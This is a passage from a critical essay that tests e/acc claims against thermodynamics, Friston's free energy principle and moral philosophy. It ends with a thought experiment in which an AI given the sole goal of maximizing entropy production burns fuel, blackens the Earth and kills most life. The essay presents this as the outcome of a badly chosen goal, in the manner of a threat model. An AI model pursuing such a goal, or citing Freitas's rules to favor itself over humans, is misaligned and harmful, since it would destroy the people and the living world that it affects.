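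That is close to what accelerationists would hope for, but Marsh quotes the same three physicists on a toy reaction that had the opposite result. Absorbing a lot of work early on produced a lasting change, but the resulting states were "less capable of absorbing work than their predecessors". This is consistent with the formula, because Ψ measures the heat given off along the way, but it counts against reading the formula as a forecast that matter will absorb ever more energy.

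Scientists who spoke to Quanta Magazine disagreed about how much the simulations mean for life. The physicist Michael Lässig called the chemical soup simulation "a pioneering study" but thought it might be too early to say whether the result applies beyond a small system with one set of rules. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer and biophysicist, wanted to see it repeated with real chemicals. Eugene Shakhnovich, who had supervised England when he was an undergraduate, called any claim that the work bears on biology "pure and shameless speculations".

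England had helped to raise expectations. In 2014 he told the same magazine that life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill". By 2017 he was more careful, and said he wasn't claiming to have learned much from his results about biological systems or the origin of life. He suggested that early life might have got some of its order "for free" from physics, and that natural selection might then have improved on it.

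Complex behavior can also appear in systems with no special ability to find energy. *Prevalence of multistability and nonstationarity in driven chemical networks* (2023) examines a large set of randomly generated reaction networks. Driving was enough to produce complex dynamics in some of them, most easily in networks with few connections, and catalysts helped. This supports the broad idea that driven matter can organize itself. But a network that oscillates, or that can settle in more than one state, may use a lot of energy or very little.

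### Robots that settle into a dance

England later worked on a different explanation of self-organization. For *Low rattling* (2021), Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues built small robots called smarticles, each with three five-centimeter links and two motorized hinges. A smarticle alone on a table can't travel by waving its arms, because they don't touch the surface, but several inside a ring push one another around. The researchers scrambled three smarticles for two minutes, set them all waving in the same repeated pattern, and tracked them for ten minutes.

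Over ten minutes, the robots fell into a few orderly "dances" rather than just jostling, and occasionally switched from one to another. More than 99 percent of the probability lay in 0.1 percent of their possible arrangements.

To explain this, Chvykov and colleagues define *rattling*, a measure of how disorderly a system's response to its drive is in a given arrangement. They took the idea from small particles in a fluid that is warmer in some places than in others. The particles collect in the colder places because they move less there and take longer to leave. Where they spread at a tenth of the rate, they end up ten times as dense. Similarly, the robots soon leave arrangements in which each wave of their arms knocks them somewhere new, and stay longer in those where the arms produce a regular motion. The probability of an arrangement is roughly proportional to exp(−γR), where R is its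 rattling and γ is a constant near 1.

The researchers tested predictions from this idea. Two different patterns of arm movement should select different dances, and they did. Robots that switched at random between the two patterns were predicted to keep to arrangements that were orderly under both. If p is the probability of an arrangement, 1/p for the mixture is proportional to 1/p for the first pattern plus 1/p for the second. An arrangement with a 5 percent share under both patterns is therefore about 25 times as likely in the mixture as one with 10 percent under the first and 0.1 percent under the second. The experiments agreed with these predictions. When the researchers made the arm movements less predictable, the dances disappeared.

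The formula favors arrangements according to how well they match the pattern of their drive, not how much energy they dissipate. Large, regular swings add nothing to rattling, so the formula can favor an arrangement that moves vigorously. It can also favor one in which the pushes cancel out and hardly anything moves; Chvykov and colleagues give crystals of self-propelled particles as an example. The formula applies only to systems messy enough to behave almost at random, and it may fail where differences in energy matter as much as differences in rattling.

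### Does life run better when it burns more?

The *Notes* call faster dissipation by living things "more optimal". *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (Baiesi and Maes, 2017) tested a similar idea with three models of processes that cells depend on.

The first model is of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo through the cell in steps of about eight nanometers, using ATP as fuel. Baiesi and Maes varied the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimoles per liter, roughly the range found in living cells. Efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that went into pulling the load, peaked at about 3.5 millimoles per liter. Above that concentration, the motor dissipated more and wasted a larger share of the fuel's energy. The second model uses a chemical oscillator to represent a body clock, and its cycles were most regular at an intermediate rate of dissipation. The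 third represents how a sense organ adjusts to a steady stimulus, as eyes do to a dim room. Its errors were also smallest at intermediate dissipation.

Baiesi and Maes also give a simple mathematical example that shows why this can happen. A walker takes random steps to the left and right while a force E pushes it to the right. In a crowded space, a harder push can jam the walker against obstacles. In their model of crowding, the average speed is proportional to (1 − e⁻ᴱ)/E, and entropy production is proportional to 1 − e⁻ᴱ. When E rises from 1 to 10, entropy production goes up by 58 percent, but the walker slows to less than a sixth of its former speed.

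A cell needs some dissipation, but beyond a certain point more of it can do harm. This counts against using entropy production to judge how well a living thing is doing. It doesn't refute England, who never claimed that cells work better the more they dissipate.

Much talk of a cosmic drive to dissipate rests on the maximum entropy production principle, a bolder idea than England's. Under this principle, a driven system with several possible steady states will settle into the one that produces entropy fastest. If it held everywhere, the accelerationists would have a much better case. It has had serious supporters. In the 1970s the climate scientist Garth Paltridge assumed that the atmosphere and oceans carry heat in the way that produces the most entropy, and got realistic temperatures from a very simple model of the Earth. In 2006 Leonid Martyushev and Vladimir Seleznev published a long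 review of the principle in physics, chemistry and biology.

Supporters could also cite a result from ecology. In *Closed ecosystems extract energy through self organized nutrient cycles*, Goyal and colleagues (2023) modeled communities of species that recycle a fixed stock of nutrients. Each species took what energy it could, and sufficiently diverse communities extracted close to the maximum possible, about 100 times as much as random collections of species. This is the best evidence here for something like the accelerationists' picture, because species acting only for themselves came close to the maximum without any overall plan. But the modeled ecosystems had to keep their nutrients circulating, and the result may not carry over to systems without that constraint.

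Baiesi and Maes reject the principle as a general law because rules of maximum or minimum entropy production generally hold only close to equilibrium, where flows are proportional to the forces behind them. Farther from equilibrium, where cells operate, the steady state also depends on how fast the system moves between its possible states, which entropy production doesn't capture. *A Drive towards Thermodynamic Efficiency for Dissipative Structures in Chemical Reaction Networks* presents simulations that suggest a rival tendency, in which some driven networks come under pressure to become thermodynamically efficient. Similar pressures may have shaped early biochemistry.

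Even close to equilibrium, whether a system minimizes or maximizes entropy production depends on what is held fixed. If an engineer sends 3 amperes through a 1-ohm and a 2-ohm resistor in parallel, 2 amperes flow through the first and 1 through the second, giving off 6 watts of heat in total. Any other split would give off more heat, so the current divides in the way that produces the least entropy. If the engineer instead connects a single 2-ohm resistor to a 6-volt battery, energy in would match energy out either at zero current, with no heat, or at 3 amperes, with 18 watts of heat. The actual current is 3 amperes, which produces more entropy. Anyone who says that nature maximizes entropy production therefore has to specify the constraints, and nobody knows how to do that for a whole civilization.

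### A tree, two planets and the universe

The LessWrong essay finds no mistake in England's derivation and asks what it predicts outside the laboratory. A tree and the soil it grows in would meet England's conditions if an imaginary wall around them let light and heat through but no matter. Sunlight would be the drive and the surroundings would be the heat bath. The tree turns some of the light into sugar and later burns the sugar, so the energy eventually leaves as heat. If the tree were gone, the bare soil would turn the light into heat straight away. A square meter that absorbs 1,000 watts and releases them at 20 °C gives off about 3.4 joules per kelvin of entropy each second, with or without the tree.

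Leaves produce slightly more entropy than bare soil because they cool themselves by evaporating water, and heat released at a lower temperature carries more entropy. If the soil were ten degrees warmer than the leaves, the difference would be three or four percent. But the other terms in the formula favor rotting. Rotting matter is closer to thermal equilibrium than a living tree, and a seed can rot far more easily than it can complete all the steps of becoming an oak. Nobody could predict from these terms that the seed will become a tree. Foresters use botany to predict that a healthy acorn in good soil has a fair chance.

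The essay's author admits that a lone tree in a box has no room for offspring, so the next test is the whole Earth. Mercury gets 4.6 to 10.6 times as much sunlight per square meter as the Earth, depending on where it is in its orbit, but its radius is only 0.38 of the Earth's. Multiplying by 0.38² gives a total of 0.7 to 1.5 times the Earth's. So Mercury, which is lifeless, takes in and gives off about as much energy as the Earth.

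Mercury is much hotter than the Earth, so the same heat carries less entropy away from it, as an accelerationist could fairly object. But that is mainly because Mercury is closer to the Sun. The Moon is a better comparison because it is as far from the Sun as we are. Out of every 100 watts of sunlight that reach it, the Earth absorbs about 70 and radiates them to space at around 255 kelvins, which carries away 0.27 joules per kelvin of entropy each second. The Moon is darker and absorbs about 89 watts, but it radiates them mostly from its hot day side, at an average of roughly 335 kelvins, so its figure is also about 0.27. This is a rough calculation, and life may well have some effect on the Earth's figure through clouds and forests, but nobody could tell from these two figures which body has life.

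The accelerationists' best reply is that intelligence can release energy that would otherwise stay stored. Sunlight turns into heat whether anyone uses it or not, but the uranium in a reactor would otherwise have kept most of its energy for billions of years. The essay concedes this and calls nuclear fission perhaps the most thermally disruptive thing people have done. A civilization that spread to other stars could also capture light that now escapes into empty space. So intelligence can raise entropy production, but whether physics makes such a civilization *likely* depends on the other terms in the formula, above all on how many hard steps lead from a lifeless, wet planet to a nuclear reactor. Nuclear power also can't explain why life appeared, because life existed for billions of years before anyone split an atom.

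Steady dissipation by living things might in principle add up over time to more than any other process, but only if a system reaches a living state and stays there. A system that enters a dead state may need an extremely improbable reversal to leave it. The essay illustrates how unlikely such reversals can be with a bacterium dividing in two. By England's own estimate of the entropy this produces, one could watch bacteria covering every planet in the galaxy for many times the age of the universe and never see two of them merge back into one.

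England's formula doesn't apply to the universe as a whole. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe does work on it, so it has no external drive and can only use up the free energy it already has. Parts of it, such as planets near stars, do meet the conditions, and an accelerationist could limit the claim to those. But then the "will of the universe" becomes a tendency of certain driven systems, and what each system tends towards depends on its details. Maximizing entropy alone would also favor black holes over civilizations, since most of the entropy that matter can produce is in black holes.

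### What the *Notes* add to the physics

Perunov and colleagues claim less about evolution than Jezos and Bayeslord do. They stress that they make their argument without referring to copying or natural selection, and in the 2016 version they call the resemblance to evolution a possible analogy. Natural selection can also favor organisms that use less energy. When two strains of bacteria live on the same scarce sugar, the strain that needs less of it to make a daughter cell may take over the dish while giving off less heat per cell.

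The formula also has no term for intelligence or markets, the next steps in the *Notes*. Sara Walker, a physicist who studies the origins of life, told Quanta Magazine that dissipation can't account for how living things take in information and respond to it. She mentioned Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm that has lasted for at least 300 years. The storm is a dissipative structure that has persisted without learning anything.

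Applying the formula to two futures of civilization, say one with many data centers and one with few, would take an enormous amount of work. Somebody would have to define each future as an observable state, count the arrangements that fit it, estimate the chance of each history running in reverse, and average the heat over the likely histories. Perunov and colleagues admit that, even for much simpler systems, anyone who knew all the reversal probabilities might as well run a full simulation. The *Notes* contain neither this calculation nor an estimate to replace it.

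Crooks's relation is well established, and so is the minimum amount of free energy that an irreversible change must dissipate. Any civilization will have to use at least that much to do anything. England's proposal that matter driven by an external energy source tends to become fitted to that source is a reasonable conjecture, with a few simulations in its favor and some counterexamples. The claim that physics exponentially favors bigger and smarter civilizations comes from the accelerationists themselves. They could drop it and still argue that groups with more energy and intelligence usually outcompete groups with less. That may well be true, but the evidence would have to come from history and economics.

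## Would a cosmic tendency give anyone a reason to serve it?

Even if accelerationists were right that matter everywhere tends towards larger, smarter civilizations that consume more energy, they would still have to explain why anyone ought to help. Iron in damp air tends to turn to iron oxide because the change uses up free energy, but sailors don't conclude that they should stop painting their hulls.

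### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, which he began publishing in 1739, David Hume noted that writers on morals moved from claims about what is the case to claims about what people ought to do. He wanted them to explain how the second followed from the first. For example, "the bridge is unsafe" doesn't by itself imply that an engineer should close it. It does if we add that engineers should not let people drown. The accelerationists' missing premise is that people ought to promote whatever the universe tends towards. This premise has little appeal, since the universe also tends towards rust and the death of every star.

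In *The Beginning and the End*, the philosopher Clément Vidal (2013) wants to base ethics on cosmic evolution, so he has good reason to resist Hume. He compares two arguments. The first is from the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who in 1851 opposed state relief for the poor because it interfered with nature's "purifying process" of weeding out the weak. The second, which hardly anyone disputes, is that we should promote biodiversity because humans need it. Vidal concludes that everybody derives values from facts, and that the real issue is how. But the biodiversity argument persuades people because they already believe that human needs matter. To accept Spencer's, they would have to believe that society should get rid of its weaker members. Facts about nature don't settle which of those beliefs to hold.

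Spencer is a close intellectual ancestor of e/acc. According to *Thermoeconomics*, he proposed a "universal law of evolution" in which energy drives both nature and human societies towards greater complexity. G. E. Moore made him a main target in *Principia Ethica* (1903), arguing that "good" can't mean the same as "more evolved". If it did, anyone who understood the terms would know that a more evolved society is better, just as they know that a bachelor is unmarried. Yet someone can understand both terms and still wonder whether it is better. Moore also complained that Spencer wavered over whether evolution made conduct good or was only a sign that it was good, because Spencer elsewhere treated life as good only if it brought more pleasure than pain. It is similarly unclear whether Verdon's "metric" for progress defines what is good or only indicates it.

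In his Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics" (1893), T. H. Huxley, the biologist who did most to defend Darwin in public, accepted natural selection but denied that people should imitate it. He pointed out that the fittest are only those that suit the conditions, and that if the northern hemisphere froze again, they might be lichens and microscopic algae. He thought moral progress depended on "combating" the cosmic process. In an introduction he added a year later, he compared civilization to a garden, which survives because a gardener keeps out the plants that would otherwise take over.

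An accelerationist could object that the gardener is also a product of nature, so gardening is part of the cosmic process. Huxley granted this. But if everything people do follows the will of the universe, so does a government ban on large data centers, and accelerationists can't appeal to that will to oppose it.

### Can anyone help the inevitable?

Verdon tells Hsu that progress is "inevitable", but in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he and Bayeslord ask readers to help it along. These positions conflict, because inevitable progress would not need the readers' help.

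An accelerationist could reply that the outcome is inevitable but people can still affect when it happens. The Sun sends 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules into space every second, and nearly all of it goes unused, so on this view delay is a loss. This position is coherent, but unused sunlight is a loss only if the energy would have done some good, and the accelerationist has to say what that good is.

Another reply is that physics makes growth likely, not certain. A patient with a 90 percent chance of recovery may still benefit from a drug that raises it to 95. But his doctor prescribes the drug because recovery would be good for him, not because it was already likely. If he had a 90 percent chance of dying, she would try even harder to prevent his death.

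### Opposite commands from the same physics

Other writers had drawn moral lessons from thermodynamics long before e/acc, and most reached conclusions opposite to e/acc's. The American writer Jeremy Rifkin held that people are "irrevocably headed toward a low-energy society" and should adopt one quickly, because delay would only increase the "entropy bill". *Development through Alternation*, a text from the Union of International Associations, quotes him at length. Like Verdon, Rifkin appeals to the second law and to inevitability, but he concludes that people should use less energy, not more. Both have trouble explaining why an inevitable change needs advocates.

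In 1912, the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed a rule: "Waste not free energy; treasure it and make the best use of it." By this rule, leaving a leaky freezer seal unrepaired is a minor moral failure, but someone who wanted to maximize entropy would leave it that way.

Vidal uses Ostwald's rule to condemn killing people and burning libraries, since both destroy organization that took a lot of energy to build. He also uses it to argue for going to the stars, citing a 1985 calculation by David Criswell that the Sun was sending 81 million gigawatts into space for every person on Earth, about four trillion times the roughly 20 kilowatts each person in the industrial countries used. So Verdon could cite Ostwald in support of capturing sunlight, but not of turning free energy into entropy faster. People who agree on every fact about the Sun can still disagree about the "best use" of the captured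 energy.

R. B. Lindsay, a physicist at Brown University, called his version the thermodynamic imperative in *The Larger Cybernetics*, a talk he gave to American scientists in December 1970. He compared living things to refrigerators and urged people "to consume as much entropy as possible", by which he meant creating order around them. He knew that the second law guarantees this effort will eventually fail and took that as a reason to keep resisting, whereas Jezos and Bayeslord want to embrace the thermodynamic tendency they see. Lindsay was also careful to write that the physics conveyed this suggestion "to me". He was worried by the social disorder of the time and used his imperative to defend rational thought in education, though he would probably have defended rational thought without it.

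The most detailed code comes from Robert Freitas's *Xenology* (1979), a book on extraterrestrial life. Freitas wanted rules that any two intelligent species could follow if they met. His basic principle, which he called a thermoethic, is that living beings should act to minimize the total entropy of the universe. From it he derived duties to avoid destroying, to preserve and to create, in that order of priority, and a presumption that every species is entitled to the biosphere it lives in.

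Some of Freitas's other rules could be dangerous for humans. He gave more rights to beings that are more "negentropic", meaning more ordered and richer in information. He thought each species should help develop beings more negentropic than itself, and should submit to what such beings do if the information gained exceeds the entropy suffered. An AI could cite those rules in its own favor. The duty not to destroy ranks above them, but Freitas judged acts by their effect on the whole universe and allowed that destroying order locally might be ethical if total order increased.

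His principle also doesn't fit the physics. When someone sorts a shuffled pack of cards, the number of possible orders falls from 52 factorial to one, which by Boltzmann's formula lowers the pack's entropy by about 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per kelvin. But her body gives off roughly 100 watts of heat, so if the job takes a minute, she adds about 20 joules per kelvin to the room, some 10²² times as much as she removed from the pack. Most of what people do to create order likewise produces far more entropy than it removes, so anyone who wanted to minimize the entropy of the universe would do as little as possible. Freitas evidently cared about life and knowledge, but entropy is a very poor measure of either.

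*The Cosmic Bellows*, an essay in natural philosophy, takes the opposite view from Lindsay. It says people exist because the universe "requires our services" in reaching thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which everything has run down. Lindsay would have agreed that the universe is running down, but he didn't think people should help it do so.

### Verdon's case against happiness

Besides appealing to destiny, Verdon gives Hsu some reasons to measure how well things are going by energy capture and persistence rather than happiness.

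He likes free energy because it is objective, meaning that anyone with the right instruments would get the same number. Body weight is objective too, but nobody infers that heavier people lead better lives. Lindsay calculated that a lecturer's voice carries about a ten-thousandth of a watt, so she would have to talk for more than a thousand years to deliver one kilowatt-hour, but he pointed out that a single word can set off enormous changes.

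Someone also has to choose which physical quantity to measure. Verdon asks both how much energy a life form uses and how long it lasts, but these two measures can rank life forms differently. A hummingbird burns energy far faster for its size than a giant tortoise, and the tortoise lives many times longer. Physics doesn't determine how to weigh energy use against lifespan.

Vidal ran into this problem with a measure devised by the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who rates complexity by the rate of energy flow per unit of mass. The Sun scores about 0.0002 watts per kilogram and the human body about 2, which seems sensible. But a dense star that pulls gas from a companion can reach about 6.5, and some go higher. Vidal thought this might be a sign that such stars were alive. Chaisson replied that they were unstable and explosive, without constructive complexity. He was probably right, but he had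 to use a criterion other than energy flow to make that argument.

Suffering is real even though it happens in someone's mind. There is a fact about whether a patient woke up in agony during surgery. Physics has no equation for agony, but it also has none for civilization or progress, which Verdon discusses.

He compares people who find his ethics too little centered on humans to those who yelled at Galileo for putting the Sun at the center. But Galileo had evidence, because he saw moons circling Jupiter and phases of Venus that the old Earth-centered model couldn't explain. No telescope could show that human lives matter less than people think, and the plague in Florence was no less terrible because the Earth had lost its central place.

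The comparison has some force against people who think that only humans matter. But the natural correction is to include other beings that can suffer or flourish, such as animals and perhaps some machines. Many effective altruists already do this, which makes them less human-centered on this point than Verdon, who mocks their "strange obsession" with shrimp farms.

He argues that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of persistence. A burn hurts because burns can kill, and he thinks a break-up hurts because it lowers a person's chances of passing on genes or ideas. He concludes that because these signals are so unreliable, people should aim at persistence itself and stop being fooled by slot machines and TikTok.

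The biology is plausible enough and may explain why creatures feel pain, but it doesn't follow that pain matters only as a warning. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped parents' genes survive, but a couple who love their adopted daughter aren't making a mistake.

People care about how they feel as well as whether they survive. Suppose a surgeon can hold a patient perfectly still during a safe operation, and the pain, though terrible, will do no lasting damage. A general anesthetic carries a tiny risk of death. If pain matters only as a warning of damage, a patient who cares only about persistence should refuse the anesthetic. Nearly everyone would take it. Similarly, a sick man might prefer two comfortable years at home to ten years on machines in constant pain. And most of us would say that a woman who enjoyed eighty years of friendship and gardening lived well, even if she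 left no children or books and so hardly persisted in Verdon's sense.

Verdon could reply that he wants civilization to last, not each person in it. But suppose the world government he fears has excellent asteroid defenses, and its miserable subjects outlast a free civilization by a thousand years. Judged by persistence alone, the tyranny did better. Verdon would surely reject that judgment, because he says of such control that "it's no way to live". He judges a way of life by more than how long it lasts.

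His argument is stronger when he attacks the pursuit of pleasure alone. Few people would want to spend their lives drugged inside a virtual-reality headset, however pleasant it was. Their reason, though, would be that they would miss friends, achievements and contact with the real world, and surviving longer in the headset would not make up for that loss.

### Variational free energy and the dark room

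Verdon takes much of his thinking about persistence from Karl Friston, whose free energy principle describes how living things and brains keep themselves going. Friston's variational free energy is a number that depends on an agent's observations (o), its beliefs (q) about their hidden causes (s), and its model of the world (p). *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives the formula as

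F = D[q(s) ∥ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The last term, −ln p(o), is called surprise, and it is larger when the model makes the observation less likely. D measures how far the agent's beliefs are from those that the model and the observation together support. D is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate directly, but an agent can use F as an upper limit on it.

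Suppose a woman wakes up and sees that her lawn is wet. In her model, the chance of rain on any night is 30 percent, and the chance of a wet lawn is 90 percent after rain and 10 percent after a dry night. The chance of a wet lawn is then 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34, so her surprise is −ln 0.34, or 1.08. If she thinks it equally likely that it rained or stayed dry, D is 0.21 and F is 1.29. If she works out that the chance that it rained is 79 percent, D falls to zero and F to 1.08. With the same model and the same lawn, more thinking can't lower F further, but she can act to bring what she sees in future closer to what she expects.

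None of these numbers is in joules. Variational free energy gets its name because F, like thermodynamic free energy, can be written as an energy-like term minus an entropy. But the woman doesn't gain any usable energy by changing her mind about the rain. Friston's agents also keep their variational free energy low, while Verdon wants civilization to capture as much usable energy as it can. *Epistemological and Ethical Implications of the Free Energy Principle* (2019), a preprint that tries to draw ethics from Friston's work, confuses the two kinds of free energy. It describes the quantity that organisms minimize as "a measure of potential thermodynamic work", which can't be right, because an animal that minimized its store of usable energy would starve.

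Verdon is more careful and says only that predicting the world is correlated with capturing energy. That is often true, since an animal has to find its food. But better prediction can also save energy, as when a driver who knows the roads burns less gasoline.

A well-known objection to Friston is that a creature that wanted to avoid surprise could sit in a dark room. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that this would reduce surprise very well but be a biological dead end. Friston's school has a good answer, which *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains. Surprise is always relative to a model, and evolution has given animals models in which they don't go hungry or thirsty for long. If a person's model gives a day of darkness without food one chance in a thousand, the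 surprise of that day is 6.9. For a bat whose model makes darkness 90 percent likely, the surprise of being in the dark is 0.1.

This rescues Friston's theory but makes it less useful to Verdon. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* shows that what minimizes free energy depends on the preferences we assume the agent has. A scientist who models a person as expecting daylight and company has assumed those goods from the start. An engineer could equally build a machine that expects darkness and silence, and it would minimize free energy by staying in the dark room forever. The mathematics doesn't make either set of expectations better than the other.

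Friston offers the principle as a description, not as moral advice. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, he explains that the brain behaves "as if" it were making sense of its inputs, much as the Moon moves as if it were a simple sphere. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) calls this a "useful explanatory fiction", because an object can fit the principle without drawing any inferences. If the description fits everything that keeps itself going, it fits a hospital and a protection racket equally well for as long as each survives, so it can't help a citizen decide which of them to support.

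"What persists, persists" is true, but it leaves open what *should* persist. Vidal calls fitness "tautologically a good value" because it implies survival, and defines it as the number of agents in the future divided by the number now. By that formula, a tumor cell that divides in two has a fitness of 2, even though its growth may kill the patient. Vidal says that people must therefore specify whether they are promoting cells, individuals or groups. He concludes that people can learn more about means than ends from evolution, and that they could use its lessons for any purpose. He looks for the ends in the direction of evolution instead, but he needs a reason to call that direction progress.

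### What could make growth good

Accelerationists could do better by openly defending a theory of value. Many philosophers are naturalists, who think that goodness is a natural property and that Moore's test proves less than he hoped. People used the word "water" competently for centuries without knowing that water is H₂O, and could sensibly have wondered whether it was. Goodness might likewise be energy capture, even though whether it is still feels like an open question.

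But chemists accepted that water is H₂O because it explained many facts, such as why burning hydrogen produces water and why an electric current splits water into two gases. An accelerationist would likewise need to show that energy capture explains the moral judgments people are most sure of. It explains some, such as why it is bad to waste food. But it poorly explains our judgments about the anesthetic and the long-lived tyranny, and the welfare of beings that can feel explains both much better. A naturalist therefore has good reason to choose welfare over energy.

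Someone could also value energy capture for its own sake, without deriving that value from anything else. I see no contradiction in that. But she could no longer claim that physics supports her goal, and most people will find that goal less attractive than health or friendship.

A more appealing defense is that growth spreads consciousness. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls the accusation that Verdon doesn't care about consciousness "literally entirely false", and the *Notes* support this. The Sun's output could run about 2 × 10²⁵ minds at 20 watts each, the power of a human brain. Anyone who thinks a good life matters wherever it occurs has a strong reason to want some of that energy captured.

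For such a person, though, energy is only a means. If unconscious machines could capture all the Sun's power and conscious beings only half, she would still choose the conscious beings if she cares about consciousness. Verdon expects conscious minds to outcompete unconscious machines, but that prediction doesn't change which of the two he would want.

Consciousness can't be all she values either, because a galaxy of minds in agony would still be conscious. She also has to value their lives going well, which brings back the concern with pleasure and suffering that Verdon wanted to leave behind.

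Valuing consciousness also weakens the case for speed. If conscious life could last another billion years, a delay of a thousand years would use up roughly a millionth of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it allowed a precaution that cut the chance of losing everything by more than one in a million. Someone who values consciousness might still want to hurry if she thought, as Verdon does, that a slower civilization is more likely to perish. But then she has to compare the dangers of going fast with those of going slowly, and she can't work out which are greater from a civilization's place on the Kardashev scale.

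## What would an AI that maximized entropy production do?

Suppose that, despite these objections, an engineer builds an AI whose only final goal is to maximize entropy production. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and Bayeslord say they want to accelerate a tendency towards "more entropy", though they don't ask for such a machine. This section considers what a machine would do if it pursued that aim literally.

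### Burn it now or save it?

An engineer building such an AI would first have to decide whether it should maximize the rate of entropy production or the total. Burning a tonne of coal releases about 29 billion joules of heat. If that heat ends up in surroundings at 288 kelvins (15 °C), it adds about 100 million joules per kelvin of entropy. An AI that maximized the rate at every moment would burn the coal today, along with every forest and gas field it could light, because unburned fuel adds nothing to today's rate.

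An AI that maximized the total entropy ever produced would probably put out fires to save the fuel. Entropy is heat divided by temperature, so coal would yield a hundred times as much entropy as it does when burned now if the AI kept it until it had a radiator big enough to release the heat at 2.9 kelvins, close to the temperature of empty space.

The two AIs would also treat a scientist differently. If she needed ten years to design a better furnace, the first AI would rather burn her drawings, while the second would pay her salary as long as the furnace would produce more entropy in the end. An AI that wanted to reach the highest possible rate of entropy production, even for a second, might save up all its fuel and burn it at once.

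### Blackening the Earth

The figures in this part and the black-hole sums further on are the author's own calculations, with rounded inputs. The Earth produces entropy mainly by taking in sunlight from a very hot body and giving the energy back as heat from a cool one:

entropy production = (4/3) × P × (1/T_Earth − 1/T_Sun)

P is the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The factor of 4/3 is there because radiation emitted into empty space carries a third more entropy than the emitting body loses (Gibbins and Haigh, 2020, *Entropy production rates of the climate*).

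*Order out of Randomness* (2017) gives the intensity of sunlight as 1,361 watts per square meter, the Sun's temperature as 5,772 kelvins, and the temperature at which the Earth radiates heat as 255 kelvins. The Earth's disk covers 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square meters and absorbs about 70 percent of the light that hits it, so the absorbed power, P, is 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Entropy production is about 6 × 10¹⁴ watts per kelvin.

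The other 30 percent bounces off clouds, ice and sand. If the Earth reflected nothing, it would absorb 43 percent more energy than it does now. It would also have to radiate at about 278 kelvins instead of 255, and warmer radiation carries less entropy per joule, so entropy production would rise by only about 30 percent. (Reflected light gains some entropy too, because it scatters in all directions. If the engineer counts that in today's figure, the increase is nearer 20 percent.)

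People use energy at a rate of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, which produces entropy at roughly 7 × 10¹⁰ watts per kelvin when it ends up as heat at ordinary temperatures. Blackening the planet would add between two and three thousand times as much. An AI that had done this could switch off every power station with almost no reduction in total entropy production.

Burning living things would produce more entropy than keeping them alive, but only briefly. They contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of it would release around 2 × 10²² joules. If the AI could do that in a day, it would more than double the Earth's entropy production that day, so an AI that maximized only the present rate would have a reason to do it. An AI that maximized the total would gain little, because the whole biosphere would release only about as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in a day and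 a half.

### What would happen under the black paint

The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square meter and gives off the same amount as heat. Goldblatt and Watson (2012) explain in *The Runaway Greenhouse* why it couldn't keep giving off more heat as it absorbed more sunlight. As the seas warm, the air fills with water vapor, which blocks heat from below. Eventually only the upper air radiates to space, and its temperature stays the same however hot the ground gets. Beyond that point, extra sunlight heats the surface without increasing the heat that escapes.

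Goldblatt and Watson cite estimates of 290 and 310 watts per square meter for this limit. A 2013 calculation put it at 282, and *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) says later studies have broadly confirmed that value. A black Earth would absorb 340, more than any of these estimates, so its surface would keep warming until it reached about 1,400 kelvins and emitted light at wavelengths that pass through steam. By then the whole ocean would have evaporated and all life would have died.

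The Earth may be a little more stable than this. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, used a three-dimensional climate model and found that dry air over the subtropics lets extra heat escape. Their model Earth stayed stable until the average sunlight reaching it rose from 341 to 375 watts per square meter. But it reflected some of that light, and unless it reflected less than a tenth, it absorbed less than a black Earth would under today's sunlight. The dry air therefore probably wouldn't prevent a runaway greenhouse on a black Earth.

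Boiling the oceans would work against the AI's goal, because some of the heat would then leave from a very hot surface, carrying little entropy per joule, and the gain of 30 percent would shrink to less than 20. Painting the ground black would also leave the clouds, which reflect much of the sunlight that Earth sends back to space. A black shell above the atmosphere would serve the goal better. If it spread its heat evenly, it would radiate at 278 kelvins (about 5 °C), and the air and ground beneath it would settle at about the same temperature, in permanent darkness. Plants and plankton would die, and then nearly everything that depends on them. Some microbes that live on chemicals deep in the rock might survive.

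All this assumes that the engineer wanted to maximize the entropy production of the whole planet, including that from sunlight. Gibbins and Haigh also describe a "material" rate, which counts only processes in matter, such as wind and rain, and is about thirty to fifty times smaller. In their model, a 25 percent thicker greenhouse warmed the surface by 5.5 kelvins and raised the material rate by 29 percent, but did not change the planetary rate. Darkening the planet enough to cause the same warming raised the planetary rate by 4 percent and the material rate by 6 percent. An AI with either goal would therefore warm the planet, but one with the material goal might begin by emitting greenhouse gases, which would not raise the planetary rate.

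A living planet would not maximize entropy production, since a black sheet would produce more entropy than a forest, whose leaves reflect a good part of the near-infrared light that falls on them. *Thermodynamic Function of Life* (2009), which links life closely to entropy production, reports that the Earth produces about 50 percent more entropy per unit of area than Venus or Mars, both apparently lifeless. Life may account for some of that gap, but differences in sunlight could also help explain it. Mars gets less than half as much sunlight as the Earth, and the clouds of Venus reflect about three quarters of what arrives there.

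### Black holes

Sunlight is a poor source of entropy for an AI that can wait. A black hole that isn't spinning has an entropy of

S/k = 4πGM² / ħc

where M is its mass, G is the gravitational constant, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. A hole with the mass of the Sun comes out at about 10⁷⁷. The Sun as it is today has only about 2 × 10⁵⁸, so crushing it into a black hole would multiply its entropy several billion billion times.

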